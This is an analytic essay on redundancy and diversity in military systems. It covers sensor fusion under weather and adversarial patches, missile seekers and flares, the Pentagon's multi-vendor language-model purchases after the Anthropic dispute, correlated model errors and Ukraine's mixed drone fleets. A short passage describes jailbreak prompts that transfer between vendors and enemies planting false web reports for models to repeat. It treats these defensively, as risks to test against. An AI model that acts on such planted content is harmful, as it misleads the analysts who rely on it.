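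Bloomfield and colleagues also showed that retraining a model can introduce new errors even as it improves overall accuracy. They retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 of the 170,603 test cases wrong that it had previously got right. If the same thing happened to a camera model, the new errors might include objects that the old model detected and the lidar misses. The camera and lidar together could then perform worse, even though the camera model was more accurate on average. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in the cart, but they could not rule it out. A military that updates its camera model every month would need to retest the combination each time.

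### Snow on the lens

Weather alone can disable a sensor. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments*, a 2025 review, reports that rain and snow severely degrade cameras and lidar while radar remains robust. If fog completely blinds the camera in the earlier example, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor can still use its radar and misses 10% of tanks, while a system that needs both sensors never fires.

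A blinded camera can also make the other sensors less useful. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two networks that combine lidar and radar. The camera improved detection when the picture was clear, but when snow, rain or fog covered the whole picture, both networks performed worse than they had without it. The table gives detection scores out of 100 for the covered pictures.

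| Network | Lidar and radar only | With a blinded camera | With a blinded camera and a reliability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

The reliability check, a small addition to the network, estimates which parts of the picture are trustworthy and reduces the influence of the rest. It prevented almost all the damage, and it made the camera an advantage when only part of the picture was covered. Park and colleagues trained it on recordings they had labelled as clean, partly covered or fully covered. When the network had to learn which parts were trustworthy without these labels, it performed worse than with no check.

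The check detects snow and water on a lens. An adversarial patch is sharp and clean in the image, so the check might well classify it as reliable. Defences designed for bad weather should be tested against deliberate attacks before they are counted as protection against an enemy.

Radar may also be less dependable in snow than the 2025 review suggests. Park and colleagues note that both lidar and radar can return only a few points from an object in severe weather. Without a camera, the L4DR network scored 76.8 in normal weather and 53.8 in heavy snow. Snow does not explain the whole drop, because the recordings show different roads and traffic in each kind of weather, and the network scored 89.7 in fog. An enemy who can choose when to attack will prefer a day when the weather has already degraded two of the three sensors.

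### Heat-seeking missiles and flares

Air forces have been through several rounds of this contest with heat-seeking missiles. These steer towards the infrared radiation from an aircraft's engine and send out no signal, so the pilot may have no warning. They caused 90% of American air combat losses between 1984 and 2009, decades after both the missiles and decoy flares had become standard equipment.

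Early seekers had a patterned disc that spun in front of a heat detector and chopped the incoming radiation into pulses. The missile steered by the timing of these pulses, without forming a picture. A flare that burned hotter and brighter than the target's engine could pull the missile away. In terms of the earlier table, a flare is a false target offered to a single sensor.

Each flare lasts only a short time, so a slow helicopter would need many. In the 1970s an American company developed jammers that emit pulses of heat, which upset the timing the missile's spinning disc depends on. Air arms in nineteen countries now use about 6,000 of these jammers. One kind of jammer could protect against several types of missile because the missiles all found their targets in much the same way.

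Missile designers responded with seekers that measure heat in two wavelength bands. A very hot object gives off a larger share of its radiation at short wavelengths than a cooler one does. Radiation at 2 micrometres is about 4.5 times as strong as at 4 micrometres for an idealised flare at 2,000 kelvins, but only about 0.6 times as strong for an idealised exhaust at 900 kelvins. A bigger or closer flare is brighter in both bands, but the ratio stays the same, so the seeker can still reject it. Requiring both measurements to fit is the right rule against a false target.

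Flare makers then developed mixtures whose radiation was closer to an engine's in both infrared bands. This was possible because measurements in the two bands are closely related, so a single change to the mixture affects both. Designers also built seekers to reject objects that slow down abruptly, as a flare does after leaving an aircraft, and some later flares had propulsion to keep up with the aircraft.

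Imaging seekers came next. The current Sidewinder, the AIM-9X, forms a coarse heat picture with a grid of 128 by 128 detectors. A single bright point no longer resembles an aircraft, and the old jammers' pulses lose much of their effect because the seeker has no spinning disc. Aircraft defences turned to lasers that dazzle the seeker, hiding the real target instead of creating a false one. A dazzled missile is better off if it can continue with a different sensor.

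Some weapons therefore combine modes, for example an infrared imager with a radar or with a receiver that follows a laser spot on the target, so the defender of an aircraft or a tank has to deal with each mode. Aircraft have long carried both flares and chaff, strips of reflective material that create false radar echoes. As with cars, the protection depends on how the seeker combines its sensors as well as on how many it has. A seeker that compares its modes will be deceived only if the false echo and the false heat appear in the same place and move together, but chaff might be enough against one that switches to radar when the infrared picture looks wrong.

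A force can also spread different seekers over different missiles. One early version of the Sidewinder, the AIM-9C, homed on reflected radar waves while other versions followed heat, so flares that defeated the heat-seekers would not have affected it. A mixed load of single-mode missiles makes the enemy counter two kinds of seeker and has no fusion stage to exploit. However, each missile has only one way to find its target, and the pilot has to fire both kinds to benefit.

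Governments keep the success rates of modern seekers and flares secret. The public record shows that each new band or mode led the enemy to develop another countermeasure, but not how long the advantage lasted. Designing a new flare and supplying it to every squadron took years. An enemy who can change an adversarial patch on a computer and print it the same day may need much less time.

### The price of another sensor

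The cost of an extra mode is hard to work out from published prices, because multi-mode weapons usually also differ from single-mode ones in range, warhead and numbers built. The Sidewinder gives a rough idea of how much guidance contributes to a missile's price. At 2019 prices, an AIM-9X Block II cost about $381,000 and a training missile about $209,000. Training missiles that stay attached to the aircraft generally have a working seeker but no live motor or warhead. If the lower price is for a missile of this kind, the seeker and its electronics could account for around half the cost of the weapon, and a second mode would add to the cost of its most expensive part.

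That is a much larger burden for a cheap drone than for a missile that costs $381,000. An extra sensor also requires more computation. When Park and colleagues added a camera to their lidar and radar networks, the amount of calculation doubled for one network and rose sevenfold for the other. On the same graphics card, the first network slowed from 5.4 to 4.3 frames per second and the second from 9.8 to 7.0. A small drone would have to power this extra computation from the same battery that keeps it in the air.

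## Language models from several vendors and the Pentagon's purchases

A second language model is easier to add than a second sensor, because it adds no weight to a drone and several companies already sell them. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text, and they can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Armed forces use them for work such as intelligence analysis, planning and logistics.

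Buying from several vendors could protect a military against three problems. A vendor might stop supplying its model, or the government might ban it. A model might make an ordinary mistake that another model would catch. An enemy might find an input that misleads one model but not the others. The American Department of Defense recently lost a supplier, and researchers have measured ordinary mistakes in some detail. There is much less public evidence about inputs chosen by an enemy.

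### Four contracts and one model

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that the firms would develop AI agents for national security missions, though the Pentagon did not say which ones.

The military had four contracts for language models, but the models were not interchangeable. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on classified networks. According to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon used it to analyse intelligence through Maven, a system that also helps commanders choose targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake.

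Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

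By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements for Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

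The department also runs an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, bringing the number of vendors to three (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was also meant to join, but the dispute ended that plan, and the department banned Claude's vendor the same year.

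### The government, the company and the critics

Officials give several sensible reasons for wanting more than one vendor, but none of them concerns an enemy who tries to fool the models. Michael's main reason is that the lead in AI changes every month or even every week, so a force tied to one company may end up with an inferior model. He also says each model has its own strengths, and that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find Grok much faster than both. He was a party to the dispute, so his account is weak evidence about the models. Another official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier it cannot easily leave.

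The government says the military must be able to use its software for all lawful purposes, and that a private company should not set the rules for the armed forces. Anthropic says the ban punishes it for refusing contract terms. In its latest court filing, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also argues that the government now has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

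Judges have also disagreed. The department had acted under two laws, and in August a federal district judge in California called its actions "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

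Some outside critics think the argument about Anthropic misses the military's larger dependence on private companies. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that the military rents its AI from a handful of firms and can do little to oversee the models or the data they use. Palantir, a data analytics company, owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Replacing the language model inside Maven doesn't change that arrangement. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, particularly in managing data, and accept the cost. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, also describes close ties between the military and all four AI companies, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

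### The cost of switching

The removal order gave staff until 2 September. The Pentagon missed the deadline by at least a month because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. About seven months passed between the order and the reported end of use, although the department's leaders wanted to move quickly. The Pentagon does not seem to have published what the move cost.

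Accounts differ on how well the move away from Claude went. Michael says it has "been great" and that all the Maven work moved months before September. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the news reports they cite for the struggle date from March, so Michael's and the BBC's accounts are more recent on that point. Neither account establishes whether the replacements do the work as well as Claude did.

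Part of the difficulty is connecting a model to the other software people use. One official told Vincent that work requiring four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blamed the portal, which did not allow users to build agents or connect a model to their email. Users will have the same problem with a new vendor's model until someone builds those connections for it.

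A spare vendor protects a force only if its model is already approved, connected and familiar to users when the first vendor is lost. The Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI throughout the dispute but still needed months to switch. Keeping a spare model ready means paying for security approval, integration and training more than once, and repeating some of that work whenever a model changes.

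More vendors also mean more frequent disruptions, though smaller ones. Suppose each vendor has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of the others. A force with one vendor has a 10% chance of losing its only model that year. A force with three has a 0.1% chance of losing all of them but a 27% chance of losing at least one.

Vendors may not drop out independently, either. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven platform, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was also about military uses of AI. A demand that one AI company refuses may well trouble others, so a government that insists on the same terms from all of them could lose two at once, though this did not happen in 2026. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that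 the break also made it easier for new suppliers to enter. EdgeRunner AI, which had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public, though its chief executive could not prove a connection.

### The same wrong answers

If a force has models from several vendors, an analyst can ask two of them the same question and compare the answers. The comparison is useful only if the models make different mistakes. AI-written programs often shared errors in the repeat of the launch-interceptor experiment, and language models that answer questions directly also often share errors.

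Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked one of the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. The paper also compared 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, and every pair matched more often than chance.

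These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. In the first set, an analyst who compared two mistaken models would on average see a disagreement 40% of the time and false confirmation the other 60%.

Using different vendors helped only a little. In the first set, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match on about 74% of their shared errors. In the second set, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, so using different vendors helped more there. But a military will want the most accurate models from each company, and in both sets the most accurate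 models had the most similar errors.

Models from different vendors can also be so closely related that buying both adds almost no diversity. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Models that share errors are also poor at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this inflated weaker models' scores, because wrong answers counted as correct if they matched the marking model's own. A force that used one vendor's model to review another's intelligence summaries could have the same problem.

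Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which shows that 20 separate choices of model can produce little variety. The 20% does not measure error, because all the firms were filling the same job and some of the rejections were presumably deserved.

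### What ten models are worth

The effective number converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent models. Suppose that N models make numerical estimates, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

Independent models would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

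effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The effective number of models in a set of ten is ten if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. If ρ is above 0, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many models a buyer adds.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Three models | Ten models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
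| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ for four small public models: Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. Each question had one true answer and one false one, and the models answered 50 at a time. Copies of the same model did not always agree, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. The correlation between different models was 0.40. At that level, ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the four tested were equivalent to about 1.8.

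A different model is thus worth more than another copy, but much less than an independent one. The same correlations can show what this means for a single check. If two models are each wrong on a share p of questions, they are both wrong on a share

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each model is wrong on 10% of questions, two independent models would both be wrong on 1% of them. Two different models, with ρ at 0.40, would both be wrong on 4.6%, and two copies of the same model, with ρ at 0.68, would both be wrong on 7.1%.

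Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where prices are supposed to combine the traders' information. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the answers right, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Accuracy was about the same in markets with 5 to 40 copies.

Giving copies of one model different roles can also lower ρ, without a second vendor. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies to play roles such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, nearly as low as the correlation between different models. This costs almost nothing, but all ten copies still depend on one supplier, and an enemy can still study one model to attack them all.

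They trace much of the sameness to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that people or another model preferred. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. This is good evidence about copies of one model, but it doesn't show that the stage makes different vendors' models more alike. It might do so if those models learn from similar preferences.

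The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which models trained on the same Internet text are especially likely to share, so the figure of 0.40 may be too high for other subjects. But the models were small, and Kim and colleagues found that errors become more alike as models improve, so the figure may be too low for more capable models.

### Forecasts from three companies

Forecasting is closer to an intelligence analyst's work than a multiple-choice test is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models.

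The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were both extremely confident and right. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". By the formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

That description is probably too strong, because the measure produces high correlations even for unrelated forecasts. Suppose two people pick their probabilities at random, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range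 comes from earlier work, not from these 568 questions.

All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This is a better sign of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would have reduced GPT-4o's bias only from 12 points to 11. The human forecasters on Metaculus were also much more accurate than any of the three models. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less biased, but a buyer would need to check whether they still err in the same direction.

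### Vendor names as a guide

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) say that vendor and model-family names are weak guides to whether models fail separately. They base this on 2025 studies by Kim and colleagues and by Shashwat Goel and colleagues. In their own experiment, from September 2026, they look for a better guide.

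Researchers collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them with a file compressor. If two answers contain similar patterns, a compressor that has just processed one can store the other in less space. They corrected for answers that merely used similar characters by repeating the comparison with the characters shuffled. The result measures how differently two models write, and a tester can calculate it without knowing how the models were built or trained.

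Tieman and Markou then gave the 38 models ten tests and counted how often each of the 703 pairs made the same mistake. On all ten tests, pairs whose writing differed more made the same mistakes less often. The correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes averaged −0.22, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote most differently.

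A correlation of −0.22 is too weak for choosing a particular pair of models, but it could help a buyer shorten a list before testing the candidates on military tasks. Even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups chosen this way perform better.

### Hard questions and similar models

All these studies compare models with a baseline for how independent models would behave, and the choice of baseline can change the result. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data sources used by Kim and colleagues, whose paper Garg also co-wrote. They used a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, so two models that both fail a hard question do not count as unusually similar.

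Suppose that no model gets the easy half of the questions wrong, and that each model gets 40% of the hard half wrong, independently of the others. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and any two models are wrong together on 8%. An analyst who ignores difficulty would expect 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and conclude that the models are alike, even though 8% is the expected rate for independent errors once difficulty is taken into account.

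When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also fitted a difficulty to each possible answer, so a wrong answer that every model tends to choose counts as difficulty too.

But a question's difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, questions in it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity became visible as other companies' models were added. The method therefore works worst when the models are alike. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and they could not say which explanation is right for Kim and colleagues' data.

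In the example, both models are wrong on 8% of questions, whether an analyst attributes this to the models being similar or the questions being hard. Eckhardt and Lee described the effect of difficulty on joint failures in software in 1985. A commander who relies on a second opinion needs to know the 8% rate, which does not depend on the choice of baseline.

Some comparisons between pairs are also still valid. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. They used the same kind of questions for both, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and changing the model does help somewhat.

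The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. If models fail together because they resemble one another, a buyer should look for one with a different lineage. But another vendor will add little if the shared failures occur because some questions are hard for any language model, and the money may be better spent on a human analyst or another source of information. A defence ministry cannot tell from the present evidence which explanation applies, and the answer may vary between tasks.

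### Inputs chosen by an enemy

These correlations come from test questions, not from an enemy's search for weaknesses, so they do not measure how well using several vendors protects against an exploit. Two models with a low correlation might still share one serious weakness, and two with a high correlation might fail together on hard questions yet need separate exploits. The effective number cannot be used to predict either case.

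Prompts designed to get past one language model's safeguards sometimes work on other vendors' models too. Testers would need to measure how often this happens with the versions the military has installed and the tasks it gives them. They would also need to use strong attacks, since weak ones made image-recognition models seem more different than they were.

An enemy may be able to mislead the language models without exploiting them, by planting false information in the data they use. Maven collects this data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. If an enemy plants a convincing false report on the web, models from three companies may all read and repeat it, just as an Airbus's computers all used the readings from its frozen vanes. Checking the report against another source would protect better against this than asking another model.

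The protection a force gets from having several models also depends on how it uses them. On the portal, users choose which model to talk to, so nobody compares answers unless a user puts the same question to a second model. An exploit that works only on ChatGPT would mislead only the people who had chosen ChatGPT, but they would get no warning.

Having models from several vendors could still help a force recover from an attack. If the force discovers that an enemy can mislead one model, it can move the work to another that the exploit does not affect. If the second model is already connected, the switch might take hours instead of the months the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

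## Mixed fleets of guns and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has dozens of kinds of gun and hundreds of kinds of drone because it needed weapons quickly and took what it could get. Nobody chose the types to cover one another's weaknesses, so Ukraine is a poor test of how well design diversity can work. It is a good guide to the problems variety causes for an army at war, and Russian jamming gives some evidence of its benefits.

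When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had about 1,176 guns and howitzers, all in Soviet calibres, and their ammunition soon ran short. *The Artillery Application by the Defense Forces of Ukraine* (Taranets and Fylypenko, 2025) reports that partner countries have since sent more than 600 guns in NATO's 155 mm calibre. By January 2023 these included 13 models from 15 countries, according to a think-tank count cited by Business Insider. In RUSI's *Lean on the Barrage* (2023), the British officer Patrick Hinton put the number of howitzer types at 14, when most countries have two or three. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's evolving missile and artillery war, from ATACMS to Bohdana howitzer* (2025), Colonel Andrii Zhuravlov of the artillery command spoke of about 30 models. His figure includes Soviet and Ukrainian guns, so the number may not have doubled.

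The drones are even more varied. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching video from the drone's camera. Ukrainska Pravda's *A thousand drones and a million more to come* (2025) reported more than 500 makers and around 600 models. The defence ministry approved just over 280 Ukrainian models in 2024 (Ukrinform, *Over 40 new unmanned aerial vehicles approved for use by Defense Forces*, 2025) and more than 550 in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine approves more than 500 drone models for service in a year*). It had approved another 650 by 22 September 2026 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems*, 2026). Approval only permits the military to use a model, and some approved models may never reach the front in large numbers.

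### Spare parts and repairs

Donated guns came with few or no spare parts, and parts from one type seldom fit another. The German PzH 2000 and the Polish Krab have the same engine but different transmissions, according to Army Technology. Pavlo Narozhnyi, who runs a charity for gunners, told Ukrainska Pravda that the Swedish Archer alone needs 22 types of lubricant (*Bohdana self-propelled guns, fierce competition with FPV drones*, 2025).

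Variety raises the number of spares an army needs even if every gun is equally reliable. Suppose a fleet of identical guns needs 16 replacements of some part in an average month, and breakdowns happen at random. A stock of 24 will be enough in about 98% of months. If the guns instead belong to 16 types with incompatible parts, each type needs one replacement a month on average, and must stock three to have enough in about 98% of months. The fleet then needs 48 spares, twice as many, and at least one of the 16 types will still run out in about one month in four.

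Hinton wrote in mid-2023 that more than a third of Ukraine's guns were out of use for maintenance and repair at any one time. Some have to be sent abroad, which can take six months to a year, and Zhuravlov says that guns of another type cannot fill in for them while they are away. The Bohdana, a 155 mm howitzer made in Ukraine, has a readiness rate of 80%. Having one type does not explain the whole difference, since the Bohdanas are also newer and their maker is close by. Heavy firing also wears out any howitzer. Narozhnyi says that mobile workshops could repair 99% of breakdowns in the American M777 on the spot once they had the right fittings for its hoses. His charity supplies such workshops, but the example suggests that an army can reduce the burden of a foreign type if it pays for local repairs.

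### Ammunition and crews

Even guns of the same calibre do not always use the same ammunition. A research report quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine hunts for British factories to deliver artillery shells* found that different countries' howitzers used different charges, fuses and sometimes shells. Ukrainian gunners calculate their aim with a program called Kropyva, which holds range tables for about 50 types and makes of ammunition. When an unfamiliar shell arrives, Narozhnyi says, the gunner writes to the program's support service to ask which known shell it resembles and what to enter.

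Drone munitions are less standardised than shells. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, complained that ten companies made detonators, each with its own screw thread, and another ten made munition bodies with different threads. He had to send the parts to a lathe operator in Kharkiv for re-threading.

Crews have to learn every type they might receive. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone operators are about to stop carrying five different controllers* (2026) reports that pilots of fibre-optic drones, which receive commands through a cable that unwinds behind them, carried three to five control systems to the front. In Censor.NET's *How can Ukraine tame "menagerie of drones" and should it be done?* (2025), Yaroslav Honchar, who heads a military technology charity, warns that a mission can fail because a crew receives batteries from an incompatible drone. Variants of one weapon can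 also need different equipment. Crews of PzH 2000 howitzers from Italy had to shout to one another because German headsets did not work with the guns.

A second type also helps only if enough people can operate it. In 2025 the ISW, a Washington research institute, cited a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russian units near Kharkiv still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic ones, which jamming cannot stop.

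### Software and testing

Using many kinds of hardware makes it harder to write good software for drones. Ukrainska Pravda reports that programmers could not build one effective, mass-produced targeting system for FPV drones because they had to support too many kinds of hardware. Work on interceptor drones had a similar problem. One company had automatic launch, another had target acquisition and a third had the controls for the final attack, but nobody had combined them.

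Giving every drone the same hardware would solve this problem, but developers could then put the same target-recognition model on all of them, and camouflage that fooled it would work along the whole front. Some variety in hardware may be worth accepting to avoid that, but only if the developers also use different models.

Testing is probably the burden that Ukraine has neglected most. The 650 approvals in 2026 amount to more than two a day, which leaves little time to test each drone against jamming, let alone against deliberate attacks on its software. A soldier told Ukrainska Pravda that repeated battery fires had destroyed equipment and sometimes whole dugouts. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that purchases slowed when the government demanded certificates and expert assessments in December 2024. The rules had loosened again by May 2026, and manufacturers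 now approve their own technical specifications and bear full responsibility for them (LB.ua, 2026). Ukraine does not seem to have published what it costs to test or update each model.

### Standardisation

Ukrainian officials have wanted fewer types for some time. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Unified standards for unmanned systems are a pressing need* (2025), deputy minister Valerii Churkin argued for dozens of standard drone models instead of hundreds, so that factories could make the best ones more cheaply and pilots could learn them faster. Churkin also wanted to cut more than 200 types of drone munition to about 20. The ministry has since approved more new drones each year than the year before.

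Even so, brigades may be buying from fewer suppliers. Since June 2025 they have been able to order FPV drones directly through an online system called DOT-Chain Defence, which began with about a dozen manufacturers. Oleksii Babenko, who heads one of those companies and has an obvious interest in this trend, says that brigades are settling on one or two suppliers and getting properly standardised drones. Central buying had not achieved this standardisation, because the procurement agency ordered drones by brand name from a General Staff list, which let manufacturers set their own prices. The ministry has moved to buying by technical specification and combat results, according to *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement*, from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP. Neither change has a published savings figure.

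Standards can do damage if officials get them wrong. Before the full-scale invasion, the army's requirements for an off-road vehicle included a central system for inflating the tyres. The drone maker Oleh Boldyriev recalls that no manufacturer in the world met the requirements, so the army bought no vehicles. Others fear that a rigid standard would leave the state with hundreds of thousands of obsolete drones.

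The artillery has moved further towards a single type of gun. Bohdanas made up about 40% of the guns at the front in October 2025, and Zhuravlov thinks they may eventually be the only model. They accept a wide range of ammunition, and the manufacturer organises the repairs. But crews who had cranes on Western guns now lift 47-kilogram shells by hand, and some have serious back injuries. A design fault in the Bohdana would also affect far more of the artillery than a fault in any donated gun. The army's plan for 2030 keeps modern foreign guns alongside Ukrainian ones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine sets 2030 roadmap to expand rocket and artillery forces* (2026).

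A more promising idea is to standardise the connections between parts and let the parts differ. *Modular Drones and a Unified VTX Standard* (Safronov, 2026) describes a plan for video transmitters that plug into any FPV drone. At present, a unit that wants to change a drone's video frequency has to take the frame apart, desolder the old transmitter and fit a new one, often at its own expense. With a common connector, the change would take seconds. The army would have only one plug to support, and its drones could still use many frequencies. The plug would be a shared part, though, and its contacts can corrode in storage. The official in charge expected about ten difficult meetings with manufacturers. *Ukraine moves away from Soviet-era military standards toward NATO-style ones* (Mukhina, 2026) reported new specifications for four types of drone on 1 December 2026.

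### Jamming a mixed fleet

Having hundreds of models did not by itself protect Ukraine's drones. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of the drones both sides used in 2024. Despite their different designs, most had the same weakness, a radio link to the pilot.

Differences in radio frequency probably help more. The best figures concern Russian drones and Ukrainian jammers. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that on one part of the front 20% of Russian drones used 400 to 490 MHz, 30% used 720 to 1,020 MHz and the rest used 2,100 to 2,300 MHz. A jammer for any one of these bands would leave at least half the drones unaffected. A jammer that covered all three would spread its power over 590 MHz. If every drone used the lowest band, the jammer could concentrate the same power on 90 MHz, and its signal at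 each frequency would be more than six times as strong.

This is one expert's estimate for one area, and it covers the frequencies in use, not the number of drones that got through. It is consistent with the recollection of a Ukrainian jamming officer, reported by Euromaidan Press, that in early 2024 Russian drones fell out of the air in front of vehicles with jammers, but that this stopped as the drones' frequencies diversified.

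Jammers have improved too. A manufacturer told Electronics360 that its newer equipment detects an approaching drone's frequency and transmits on it. Such a jammer removes much of the benefit of variety, at least when drones arrive one at a time. Armada International's *Band on the Run* adds that drones cannot spread to new frequencies forever, because they have limited antenna space and battery power.

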